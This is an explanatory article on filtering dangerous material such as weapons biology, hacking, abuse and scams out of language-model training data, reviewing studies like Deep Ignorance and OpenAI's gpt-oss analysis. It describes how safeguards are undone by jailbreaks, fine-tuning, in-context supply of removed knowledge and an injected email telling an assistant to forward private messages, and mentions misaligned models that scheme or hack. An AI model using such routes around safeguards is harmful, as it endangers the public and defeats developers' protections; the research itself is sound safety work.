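# Filtering harmful material from AI training data, and what it costs in detecting malicious content

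## What data filtering is, and why detection complicates it

Data filtering removes selected material from a language model's training text before the model learns from it. Much of it is routine cleanup, such as removing duplicate pages and spam. Some developers also filter for safety, because a model that was never trained on instructions for culturing a dangerous pathogen or breaking into a server will have trouble explaining either to a user. But recognising malicious content also takes knowledge. A person who has never seen a fraudulent invoice may well pay one, and a model that was never trained on examples of scams could be just as easy to fool.

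### How a model learns, and where a filter acts

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a process in which the model works through examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it makes fewer mistakes. The report gives the example of a model that has seen enough nineteenth-century romantic English poetry to both recognise new poems in that style and write its own. In the same way, a model trained on phishing emails can learn both to detect them and to write them, so removing those emails from the training data could weaken both abilities.

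Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the size of that model's training text as more than 10 trillion tokens. Predicting text well requires knowledge as well as grammar. For example, a model can better continue a sentence about how vaccines work if its weights encode something about vaccines. The model therefore picks up facts and skills as a by-product of learning to predict text, including unwanted ones.

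Post-training comes later and shapes how the model behaves. It turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and it trains the model to refuse some requests. Anthropic (2026) writes in its public summaries of the Claude models that pretraining gives a model its language capabilities, while post-training aims to make it an effective assistant that acts on the company's stated values. Jeff Wu's *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), an essay that later researchers cite for the case against filtering, describes the two stages as "learning knowledge" and then "learning behavior". In practice the division is less clear. When the Chinese developer Moonshot wanted its Kimi K3.1 Pro to be worse at hacking, it removed cyber-related data from the later trial-and-reward training as well as from the corpus, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*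 (2026).

A pretraining filter acts before any of this starts. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an Anthropic study of weapons-related text, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small existing model to score every document for harmfulness. They discarded the documents above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The scoring model is a harm classifier, a term that also covers models that screen users' requests and a finished model's answers. There are also cruder tools, such as keyword rules and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. OpenAI says its screening for illegal material may include both.

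A developer's statement that it "filtered" its data can mean little, because most filtering of web text aims at quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) notes that even quality filtering conflicts with the usual way of improving models, which is to train on more data. The safety filtering section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and the model's developers promise to add detection tailored to individual harms in the future.

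To measure what a filter does, researchers train a filtered model on the reduced corpus and an otherwise identical unfiltered baseline on the full corpus. The removed domain is the subject they want to filter out, and the retained domain is everything the model should still learn. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the closely related subject of biology. They compared document-level filtering, which removes whole documents, with token-level filtering, which removes only the harmful words and word-pieces inside them. One of the texts they labelled is an article on hydroponic farming that briefly mentions E. coli and salmonella. A document-level filter must keep or discard the entire article, whereas a token-level filter can remove a few medical words and keep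 the text about farming.

Recall and precision measure a filter's mistakes. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Suppose 100 documents in a corpus explain how to make a nerve agent, and the classifier flags 150 documents, including 90 of those 100. Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and precision is 90 out of 150, or 60%. The filter misses ten dangerous documents and removes 60 harmless ones, which might be chemistry lectures. Lowering the threshold for flagging a document would catch more of the ten but also remove more harmless documents.

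Views differ on how much recall is enough. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* that fully removing a capability requires near-perfect recall. Shay Ben-Moshe (2023), in *On excluding dangerous information from training*, expected that a filter could miss a moderate share of the harmful material and still be mostly effective, because the models of the time needed many examples to learn anything.

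### Three kinds of harmful material

Lists of what to filter tend to group together material that poses quite different problems for a filter. For example, an introduction by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, names misinformation, instructions for dangerous activities and offensive content in a single sentence.

Abusive or hateful text is harmful in itself. Most of its words also appear in harmless text, and a slur quoted in a history book differs from one that somebody shouts, so the usual filters are imprecise. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits four of them, including a plain list of sexual vocabulary and HateBERT, a model further trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. Toxicity identification is the ability to tell whether a given text is abusive or hateful. It is separate from the tendency to write such text, so a model can be good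 at identifying abuse and still produce it.

Dangerous technical knowledge, such as weapons chemistry or software exploits, causes harm only when someone uses it. Documents containing it often use specialised vocabulary, which helps a filter find them. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of biological threats by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, starts from a list of about 6,000 terms relatively specific to such documents. The harder problem is that much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. BlueDot gives the example of virology, where the same facts could help someone design a vaccine or a new pathogen.

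In computer security, harmful material can be hard to separate from useful material. Ben-Moshe proposed excluding specific vulnerabilities, techniques for exploiting them, and hacking tools. A commenter objected that a model without security knowledge will write insecure code, and that people will deploy it despite any warnings from the model. Ben-Moshe agreed that common vulnerabilities should probably stay in the data, but maintained that programmers do not need offensive techniques to write safe software.

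Deceptive text, such as scams and misinformation, may be the most difficult case. A good scam email contains no forbidden words or secret techniques. It is harmful because it is false and its sender wants the reader to believe it, and neither is necessarily apparent from the wording. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* acknowledges that false text could look identical to high-quality text, though its authors did not find large amounts of such text on the web. BlueDot suggests that a model that has seen misinformation may detect it more reliably and write critiques that help users spot it.

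Some proposals extend this category to deception by AI systems themselves. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a forum post, proposes using existing models to remove or rewrite training text that shows deception or power-seeking, so that new models don't learn it. Chen and colleagues suggest removing from the training data research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to scheme or commit sabotage.

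Results for one kind of material may not apply to another. Rathi and Radford, whose work concerns medicine, think a model can distinguish a subject it has never studied from everything else much more easily than it can distinguish toxic text from harmless text.

### Three models and one scam email

A company's bookkeeper might receive an email that appears to come from a regular supplier. It says the supplier has changed banks and asks the bookkeeper to send this month's payment to the new account by five o'clock. Three separate models may have to deal with this email.

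The corpus filter could come across the email on a web page, long before the new model exists. It has to distinguish a template that a fraudster posted for others to copy from a bank's warning page that quotes it word for word. Its builders can train it on as much malicious text as they like, because the public never interacts with it and its familiarity with fraud does little harm. BlueDot describes training a classifier on Wikipedia entries as examples of good text and spam emails as examples of bad, and HateBERT's makers did something similar with abusive text.

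A user might ask the new model, which was trained only on the data the filter kept, to help write the scam email, perhaps calling it a "supplier notice". The model then has to recognize the fraud in the request. Or the bookkeeper might paste in the message and ask whether it is genuine. Models that act on a user's behalf also read inboxes themselves, and Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for Claude to forward private messages to an attacker. In all these cases, the new model can still use in-context information, which comes from the prompt or a search tool rather than from training. An example is a list of warning signs for payment fraud.

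The screening detector works after release, reading requests and answers as they pass and blocking some of them. It has to recognize that a conversation is producing a fraudulent payment demand even if the user asks for the letterhead in one message and the change of bank in another. Anthropic runs automated filters of this sort against attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. A developer could train the detector on a different corpus from the new model's, including every scam filtered out of the new model's training data.

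That arrangement depends on the developer running the service. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once they are released, the developer can no longer see how people use the model, and users can bypass safeguards such as content filters (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). The bookkeeper's fraudster could run a copy without the detector.

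### Removing a capability, or training a model not to use it

A model's capabilities are what it can do, including when someone works hard to bring them out, while its behaviour is what it does when asked. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it, and they class refusal training as suppression. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of models, relays the view that such training is often a behavioural "wrapper" around capabilities that remain underneath. Filtering aims to remove the capability. EleutherAI argues that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help with one, even if it never refuses.

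The difference matters most under attack. A cleverly worded prompt, known as a jailbreak, can get past a trained refusal. So can fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. EleutherAI notes that users of open-weight models can even remove safeguards this way by accident. A filtered model takes more work to attack because someone has to put the missing knowledge back, though fine-tuning on enough of the dangerous documents can do this. BlueDot and Siddiqui and colleagues both warn that a model might also work out harmful methods from harmless sources.

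The same distinction applies to recognition. A model may fail to flag the scam because it cannot tell it from honest mail, or because nobody trained it to flag scams. Researchers can separate these cases with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes a text). If a probe can sort scams from real invoices using only the activations, the model contains the information needed to tell them apart, regardless of what it writes in reply.

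### The dilemma in four premises

The objection to filtering is easier to examine as an argument in steps:

1. Filtering harmful text out of pretraining reduces what a model knows about that harm.
2. Recognising harm takes such knowledge.
3. Safety takes recognition: a model has to notice malicious requests and malicious content in order to refuse, warn its users and resist tricks.
4. Developers compete, so one that filters and ends up with a weaker product loses ground to one that does not.

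If premises 1 to 3 hold, filtering makes a model's capabilities safer but leaves it worse at detecting harmful content. Competition then gives every developer a reason to let others accept that loss in detection. The argument works only if recognizing harmful content requires the same knowledge that the filter removes. Noticing that a request concerns nerve agents takes far less knowledge than making one.

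Those who favour removal mostly deny premise 3, at least for technical subjects. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesises that attackers will find it much harder to get harmful behaviour out of a model that never learned the unsafe material. A model with little to reveal also has less need to detect malicious users. Ben-Moshe also denies premise 4, arguing that most legitimate uses do not need offensive cyber knowledge, so most companies and open-source groups have no strong incentive to keep it in the data.

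Wu accepts that a model must see harmful content to recognize it, and must recognize it to be safe. Wu prefers to keep the racist documents in pretraining and then teach the model to argue against them. Wu compares this to raising a child to oppose racism, where parents should teach the child about it, but calls the analogy very imperfect. Wu also doubts that recognition will require exposure, at least in the long run, because better models will infer the intent behind a racist essay without having read anything like it.

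In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filter out some harmful text, but they also tag harmful passages, rephrase some with explanatory context, and add examples of refusal to the pretraining data, so that the model learns about the harm in a different form. Premise 1 applies only to the text they delete.

Rathi and Radford dispute premise 2. They hold that developers can still train a model to refuse questions about a subject it never learned, a claim that some experiments support and others contradict. Others can accept that safety requires recognizing harmful content but deny that the new model has to recognize it, since a separate detector could screen for it. Siddiqui and colleagues advise combining controls on the data, the training and the deployed system, which is compatible with using such a detector.

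The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. This gives premise 4 some general support, but it doesn't show how much a developer loses by using a filter, and Moonshot applied its cyber filter to the model it presented as its most capable in that size class.

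## The case for removing dangerous material before training

Refusal training gives an open-weight model little protection, because fine-tuning can undo it. Each fine-tuning step adjusts the model's weights slightly using a small batch of text. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a few hundred steps can undo even protections that researchers designed to survive fine-tuning. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. If a model was trained without the dangerous material, an attacker gains very little by removing its refusals.

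### Ben-Moshe's proposal

Ben-Moshe argued for filtering in 2023 in *On excluding dangerous information from training*, mainly with examples from cybersecurity. Ben-Moshe's view was that offensive security knowledge is narrow and self-contained, so a model trained without it would be about as good at everything else. Ben-Moshe also thought this material would be easy to detect, perhaps with a classifier built from a small language model. Some material was more debatable, such as technical accounts of real break-ins and the Linux code that handles network traffic, which attackers study for weaknesses.

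Filtering would make misuse harder. Someone who wanted a hacking assistant would have to train an advanced model, or obtain the weights of an existing one and fine-tune it, and either would take skill, money and time. Ben-Moshe also expected filtering to reduce the danger from a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, because many accounts of how such a model could do serious harm involve hacking. Security testers, scientists and militaries who need offensive knowledge could still train narrow models for the purpose.

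Ben-Moshe thought 2023 was a good time to set a norm, because public interest in AI risk had just surged. Cautious developers could start filtering voluntarily, and less cautious ones might follow once standard tools made it cheap, if only to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Ben-Moshe also saw the proposal as a good test case for regulating training data, since the rule would be simple and cost developers little.

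Ben-Moshe did not claim that filtering would solve alignment or do much about a superintelligent system, and agreed with a commenter who worried about an AI smart enough to learn hacking from scratch. A filtered model could find the missing information on the internet or invent the techniques itself. Ben-Moshe expected both abilities to come later than other sources of danger from misaligned models, so filtering would buy time for safety research. The expectation about looking things up has not held up, since assistants that search the web were already common by 2025.

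### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

Ben-Moshe's post contained no experiment. EleutherAI ran one on biology in 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published the results in 2026.

The researchers used a benchmark called WMDP-Bio as a proxy for real weapons knowledge. It has roughly 1,200 multiple-choice questions, written by subject experts, about biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. One question asks which viral vector is good at transferring genes into cells. The benchmark comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects and 66,360 papers on general biology. If a filter can keep a model from learning the proxy knowledge, it might also work on the dangerous knowledge.

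Their filter has two stages, because running a classifier over more than 400 million documents would be slow and most of them have nothing to do with biology. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, an existing language model, read the papers on threat-related subjects and extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. A second pass checked that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. Searching for the terms on the resulting blocklist takes very little compute, and any document with fewer than two of them stays in the corpus.

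About 8.4% of the pretraining documents contained two or more listed terms. These documents can go to a small classifier, which judges each one as a whole. For example, a public-health notice about covering your mouth when you cough might contain "pathogens" and one other listed term, and the classifier should let it through. The researchers trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles to prepare the classifier for other kinds of text.

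The blocklist on its own has high recall but low precision. On a test set that included web documents, it caught 98% of the threat-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. A random sample of its terms in *Deep Ignorance* includes "coronaviruses", the Latin name of a common mosquito, and a standard liquid for growing cells. Much harmless biology writing mentions two such terms, which explains the low precision.

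The researchers compared two main versions of the filter. The Strong Filter removes everything that the blocklist flags. The Weak Filter does the same in the main part of pretraining, but uses the classifier in a final phase of 50 billion tokens that contains much more science. It replaces the documents removed from that phase with ones that the blocklist flagged but the classifier approved, so that the model still trains on a normal amount of biology.

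All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Training for the filtered models repeated a little of the text left after filtering to reach the same total as the unfiltered baseline.

The filter needed little computation compared with training. The researchers estimated that one training run took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations, using the formula 8.32 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens). Building the two-stage filter and applying it to the whole corpus took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of that. About half of the filter's computation went to generating examples to train the classifier, which a developer has to do only once. A larger model trained on the same corpus would need no more filtering, so the percentage should fall as models grow.

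### What the filtered models knew

Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a cloze version, in which the model rates how likely each answer is as a continuation of the question, without being shown the other options. The highest-rated answer counts as its choice.

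EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page for the unfiltered baseline, lists every model's scores. The general average in the table below covers MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, and tests of physical common sense, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning. The Extra Weak Filter uses the classifier throughout, with a much higher threshold for removing a document. Circuit breaking is a rival method that leaves the training data alone and trains the finished model to scramble its internal activations when it processes text on the forbidden subject. The version in the table has extra training against attacks.

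| Model | Threat-related biology, multiple choice | Threat-related biology, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Extra Weak Filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 55.8% |
| Weak Filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong Filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% | 56.4% |

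The filtered models do about as well as random guessing on the cloze test, but better than that on the multiple-choice test. The baseline scores 18 points above chance on multiple choice and the Weak Filter model scores 9 points above it, so filtering removed about half of the advantage. Some of what is left may be skill at eliminating wrong options, but the paper's summary that filtering brings the model close to random chance fits only the cloze result. If nobody tampers with the model, circuit breaking lowers multiple-choice scores more than filtering does, and cloze scores by about the same amount.

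Filtering seems to reduce general ability only slightly. On MMLU, the Weak Filter model loses 0.1 points and the Strong Filter model loses 1.7. The Weak Filter model's higher general average shouldn't be taken as a benefit of filtering, because nearly all of the gain comes from the reading comprehension test, on which even the unfiltered baseline dropped by 16 points during the last phase of training. The paper describes it as surprising that removing so much harmless text had so little effect, and concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

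The Extra Weak Filter would interest a developer worried about losing data. It removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2% of those in the final phase, yet achieved about 60% of the Strong Filter's reduction, averaged over the two biology tests.

Other experiments also support filtering. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used it to cut a model's above-chance accuracy on a test of weapons knowledge by a third, and Rathi and Radford found that filtering can tolerate labeling errors if pretraining uses enough computation. But the *Deep Ignorance* models are weak. The researchers stopped training them once the baseline passed 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test, and the models answer fewer than half of the MMLU questions correctly. They also had no post-training, so they can't follow instructions or hold a conversation. The tests measure which facts a model learned and don't establish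 whether it could help someone carry out an attack.

### OpenAI's result

O'Brien has said that the positive findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative findings on gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. OpenAI said it filtered the model's pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). The company reused filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o.

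Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To measure the effect, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general abilities and no such cut. They first trained o4-mini to stop refusing, using the same mixture of data as for gpt-oss, so that refusals would not distort the comparison. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology, but it did about as well, and the researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They found this partly reassuring, because it suggested that an attacker who trains gpt-oss on more biology text may not gain much quickly.

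This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because OpenAI tested something much milder. If a fact appears in 100 papers and a developer removes half of them at random, about 50 remain, which may be enough for a large model to learn the fact. EleutherAI's blocklist was designed to remove all 100. EleutherAI's Extra Weak Filter also had a clear effect after removing less than 1% of pretraining documents, which suggests that the choice of documents matters more than the number removed.

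OpenAI's comparison is also less controlled. gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models, and any other difference in their training could have hidden an effect of the cut. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of the reused GPT-4o filters, since Wallace and colleagues name only the halved datasets as the difference between the two models. The result is therefore good evidence that reducing biology data in general has little effect, but weak evidence about how well a thorough filter would work.

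The case for filtering would be easier to judge if companies published more. OpenAI has not said how much text its filters removed or how accurate they were. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big developers have the resources for this kind of study but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

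### Training the knowledge back in

To see whether filtering survives tampering, the EleutherAI team fine-tuned their models on the 24,453 threat-related papers for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. This was a severe test because the benchmark's questions came from the same body of papers. The attack was also longer than any the team found in earlier work on comparable models.

All the filtered models learned some of the missing biology, but they still scored noticeably below the unfiltered baseline. A model with only circuit breaking returned to the baseline score after a small amount of the same training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which contained no threat-related biology, also undid circuit breaking. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore remove this safeguard by accident. The filtered models learned none of the missing biology from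 the same Wikipedia training.

The filtered models did less well against some other attacks. Putting 16 worked examples in the prompt raised their scores more than it raised those of circuit-broken models. Altering the filtered models' internal activations also raised their multiple-choice scores, but not their cloze scores. The researchers suspect that this attack improved the models' test-taking rather than their knowledge of biology. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted attacks better than models with only one of them.

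*Deep Ignorance* claims that filtering makes a model resistant to tampering, but says it probably won't withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. The paper concedes that 10,000 steps is not very many. Its own attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more for little extra money. It suggests that an attacker's main obstacle will be finding suitable text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and those cover a harmless proxy. A collection of dangerous documents might be much harder to assemble, although the paper admits that nobody knows how good it would have to be.

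This obstacle is smaller than the price suggests. Most of the text the filter removed was already on the open web, so an attacker would be paying mainly for the expertise to pick out the useful parts. The filter does this same sorting, and the team decided not to release the documents it removed.

The team also tried to go beyond removing knowledge by teaching the models false biology. They had another language model rewrite the threat-related papers with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and mixed these into the final phase of training. This didn't help, and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because biological-sounding text helped them guess what a right answer looks like.

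Resistance to fine-tuning may be limited to technical knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* reports attacks on models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text without toxic and otherwise harmful material. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. The paper's speculative explanation is that a technical fact, such as which mutation makes a virus spread through the air, comes from a small number of documents and has to be exactly right to be useful. Being abusive takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text. If this explanation is right, the argument for filtering applies to weapons and perhaps hacking, but not to hate speech.

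### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

An attacker may not need to train the knowledge back into a filtered model if the prompt can supply it. To test this, the EleutherAI team wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of the threat-related papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered baseline when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer.

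This result is the opposite of what a developer wants from a safeguard, but it isn't surprising, because the filter removed facts about certain viruses and left the model with the general biology and reading skills it needs to understand a paper about them. The test was also easy, since every prompt contained the right passage and nothing misleading. A real attacker would have to find the right text first, though a model with a search tool could help with that too.

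Circuit breaking did block this route. Models with it failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer, because the method interferes with any processing of the subject, including information in the prompt. But fine-tuning can remove circuit breaking. None of the models, including those that combined filtering with circuit breaking, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

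Critics of filtering argue that it adds little protection to a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's own service. The developer controls fine-tuning and can monitor prompts, and critics point out that monitoring that reliably stops a model from using dangerous documents it finds online can also stop it from using what it remembers. This is a good argument if the monitoring is reliable, but some attacks on closed models get past it, and a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge can then reveal less. The argument doesn't apply to open-weight models.

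A closed service could even use the open-book result. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a provider could connect its filtered model to a database of dual-use biology only for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. O'Brien has since proposed a two-model variant in which nearly everyone would use the filtered model and registered scientists would get a copy trained further on the removed text.

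### Working the knowledge out

A capable model might also reconstruct what the filter removed. Suppose a developer filters out every text about bombs but keeps physics and chemistry. The model then can't answer a question about building a bomb, but a user could instead ask for a compact device that releases a lot of energy in under a second, and a model that reasons well might arrive at the same thing. People invented all the existing weapons without reading about them first. If this objection is right, a model would reconstruct the knowledge with the same reasoning that makes it useful for ordinary science, so a developer couldn't remove that ability without making the model less useful.

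Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, said that the company had considered filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons but decided against it. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. A filter broad enough to have a larger effect would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei expected the problem to grow as models do more of their own research with tools.

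O'Brien welcomed the information but did not think it settled much, because Anthropic gave no figures and did not describe the filter or the tests. He also asked whether the company had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In his own experiments, adding general biology material made up for most of the loss in harmless knowledge. Without those details from Anthropic, it is hard to know whether the company ran into a limit of filtering itself or only of the filters it tried.

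Defenders of filtering have offered several replies to the objection that a model could work out the missing knowledge for itself. One is that language models are poor at invention. That was a fair point about the models of 2025, but developers are working hard to remove this weakness, and the people who raised the objection were mostly worried about later models. A better reply is that a filter only has to make the knowledge hard to reach. Inventing a method when the whole pattern is missing from the training data is much harder than recalling one, even for a model that could eventually manage it, and an attacker with limited skill may not notice when the model's invention is wrong.

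How much a model can work out also depends on the subject. It can't deduce how a particular virus behaved in a particular laboratory, because somebody had to do the experiment. But if it can read and run code, it can look for a flaw in software, try to exploit it, see what happens and try again, without having read about earlier attacks. The rederivation objection is therefore stronger against Ben-Moshe's main example, cybersecurity, than against the biology that EleutherAI tested.

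There is little direct evidence on whether stronger models can rederive what filtering removes. Some people think that better generalisation already explains why Anthropic became less keen on filtering after its encouraging early experiment. Others reply that nobody has published a result showing this. The *Deep Ignorance* models are too weak to rederive much, so their ignorance is little guide to what a strong reasoner could work out. A proper test would be to train filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes and see whether the gap between them shrinks as size increases. EleutherAI has wanted to run that experiment but lacked the computing power.

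### O'Brien's reassessment

In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because attackers can fine-tune the model on the missing material or put it in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* had already described both weaknesses. O'Brien had changed his mind about how much they matter, though he had not found an error in the results. He also worried that the paper had given too optimistic a picture by concentrating on what filtering could do rather than on how to defeat it.

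The change goes back to a footnote in the paper, which played down the open-book result on the grounds that an attacker with a search tool could read the search results without the model's help. That made sense in the summer of 2025, when O'Brien thought of a model mainly as a chatbot that answers questions. By the autumn of 2026, he had AI agents running his experiments day and night, and they helped him enormously even though he already knew how to program. Similarly, somebody who can find the relevant papers might still gain a great deal from a model that reads them, plans the work and fixes mistakes. A filtered model that reads well could do much of this.

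O'Brien now wants developers to work on open models that cannot learn the removed subject later, or reason about it when someone supplies the information. He thinks this is a scientific problem that more effort on known techniques will not solve. He expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but stop working as models improve.

He was also concerned that companies had begun to treat filtering as a complete answer, and mentioned Moonshot's filtered Kimi model, whose published results he found fairly weak. One reply disputed that companies were doing this, noting that developers of open models had said very little about filtering. Part of O'Brien's own complaint was that these developers had barely started filtering, even though it is the simplest protection available to them.

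## The case that a model must see harmful text to recognise it

O'Brien questions whether a filtered model stays ignorant. Jeff Wu argued in 2021 that ignorance is the wrong goal, at least for something like racism. Wu's short essay, *Filtering vs finetuning*, contains no experiments, but researchers have since tested several of its ideas.

### Wu's anti-racist model

In 2021 companies were already selling products built on models with little training beyond pretraining. Such a model might respond to some prompts by insulting people or encouraging suicide, and nobody could offer much assurance that it wouldn't. Wu used racism as an example and asked how to build an anti-racist model.

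Wu calls filtering a compelling and practical fix. But a user can still ask the filtered model for an essay defending an openly racist thesis. Although the model has never read such an essay, it has read many other persuasive essays and perhaps some statements resembling the thesis, and it may be able to combine them. Wu would rather fine-tune the model to argue against the thesis.

Wu concedes that fine-tuning is harder than filtering. Someone has to produce good training examples, probably with people checking them, and decide exactly how the model should respond. A developer who filters can avoid many of these decisions by removing anything doubtful. Wu sees this as a weakness, because the developer still hasn't decided how the model should respond to a racist prompt. The right response may be rare in web text, and people may disagree about what it is.

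Wu expected filtering to work less well as models got better at generalising past it, and fine-tuning to work better because models would need fewer examples. By the same reasoning, a better model should need less exposure to racism to recognise it. Wu had no strong opinion about what developers should do at the time, and disclosed that Wu's own job included this kind of fine-tuning.

BlueDot Impact, which makes a similar argument about detecting misinformation, suggests that developers might have to train several versions of a model on different amounts of harmful content and see which is safest. Researchers have done something close to this with abusive text.

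### What would have to be true

The argument holds only if a model learns what a harm is mainly from examples of it. This isn't obviously true of racism, because a corpus without racist essays can still contain history books, court rulings and anti-racist writing, which describe racism and often quote it.

The filter also has to remove enough examples to affect detection. Suppose 1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus is abusive and a filter catches 90% of it. That leaves 10 billion tokens of abuse, which is more than a person could read in a lifetime and may be enough for a model to learn to recognise it.

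For the argument to hold, the loss must also persist through post-training, when developers already show their models examples of abuse and harmful requests. If a few thousand labelled examples restore what the filter took away, filtering does little to reduce the final model's ability to recognise harmful text.

Finally, the improvement in recognition has to outweigh the risks of training on abusive text. Such training also teaches the model to write abuse, so the developer needs a way to suppress that ability afterwards without damaging the rest of the model.

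### Filtering web text for abuse

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, ran the first large test. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each to see how choices about training text, including toxicity filtering, affect a model. They used C4, a 2019 snapshot of English web pages, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources including books, code and scientific papers.

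The researchers scored each document's toxicity from 0 to 1 using Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit trained on comments from online forums. They removed every document above a threshold, which they lowered in five steps from 0.95 to 0.3. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the documents with the lowest scores.

They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested it on four sets of new examples. To measure toxic generation, they gave the models prompts likely to draw out abuse and scored the responses with Perspective. The table shows the average change, in percent, relative to a model trained on all of C4.

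| Filter applied to C4 | Text kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (removes least toxic) | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.95 | 98% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
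| Toxicity, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |
| Quality, strictest threshold | 46% | +1.8 | +9.6 | +0.7 |

Heavier toxicity filtering reduced the models' ability to write abuse far more than their ability to identify it. The strictest filter cut toxic generation by half and toxicity identification by about 5%. On the Pile, an equally strict filter cut generation by 31.1% and identification by 2.7%.

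Most of the loss on C4 came from the two DynaHate test sets, whose examples are meant to fool classifiers. The strictest filter lowered the score on the later set from 84.2 to 75.6. On another test set, Toxigen, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Filtering may therefore most weaken a model's ability to recognise disguised abuse, although Toxigen, where the score barely fell, also contains a lot of subtle hate speech.

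A model trained on heavily filtered text still identified most of the abuse, so these results don't support the claim that a model must see harmful text to recognise it. They do suggest that some of the loss is lasting, because it remained after the researchers fine-tuned the models on the task they were testing.

A filtered model also trains on less text, which could explain some of the decline, as Longpre and colleagues suggest for question answering. But their quality filter, which keeps documents that resemble Wikipedia pages and books, removed more than half of C4, and the model still got better at identifying abuse. Removing particular sources from the Pile also suggests that the kind of text removed matters more than the amount. Books make up about 7% of the Pile and have an unusually high share of profanity and sexual content. Without them, identification fell by 1.3% and toxic generation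 by 6.2%. Removing all the code and mathematics, which is 19% of the corpus, changed both by less than 1%.

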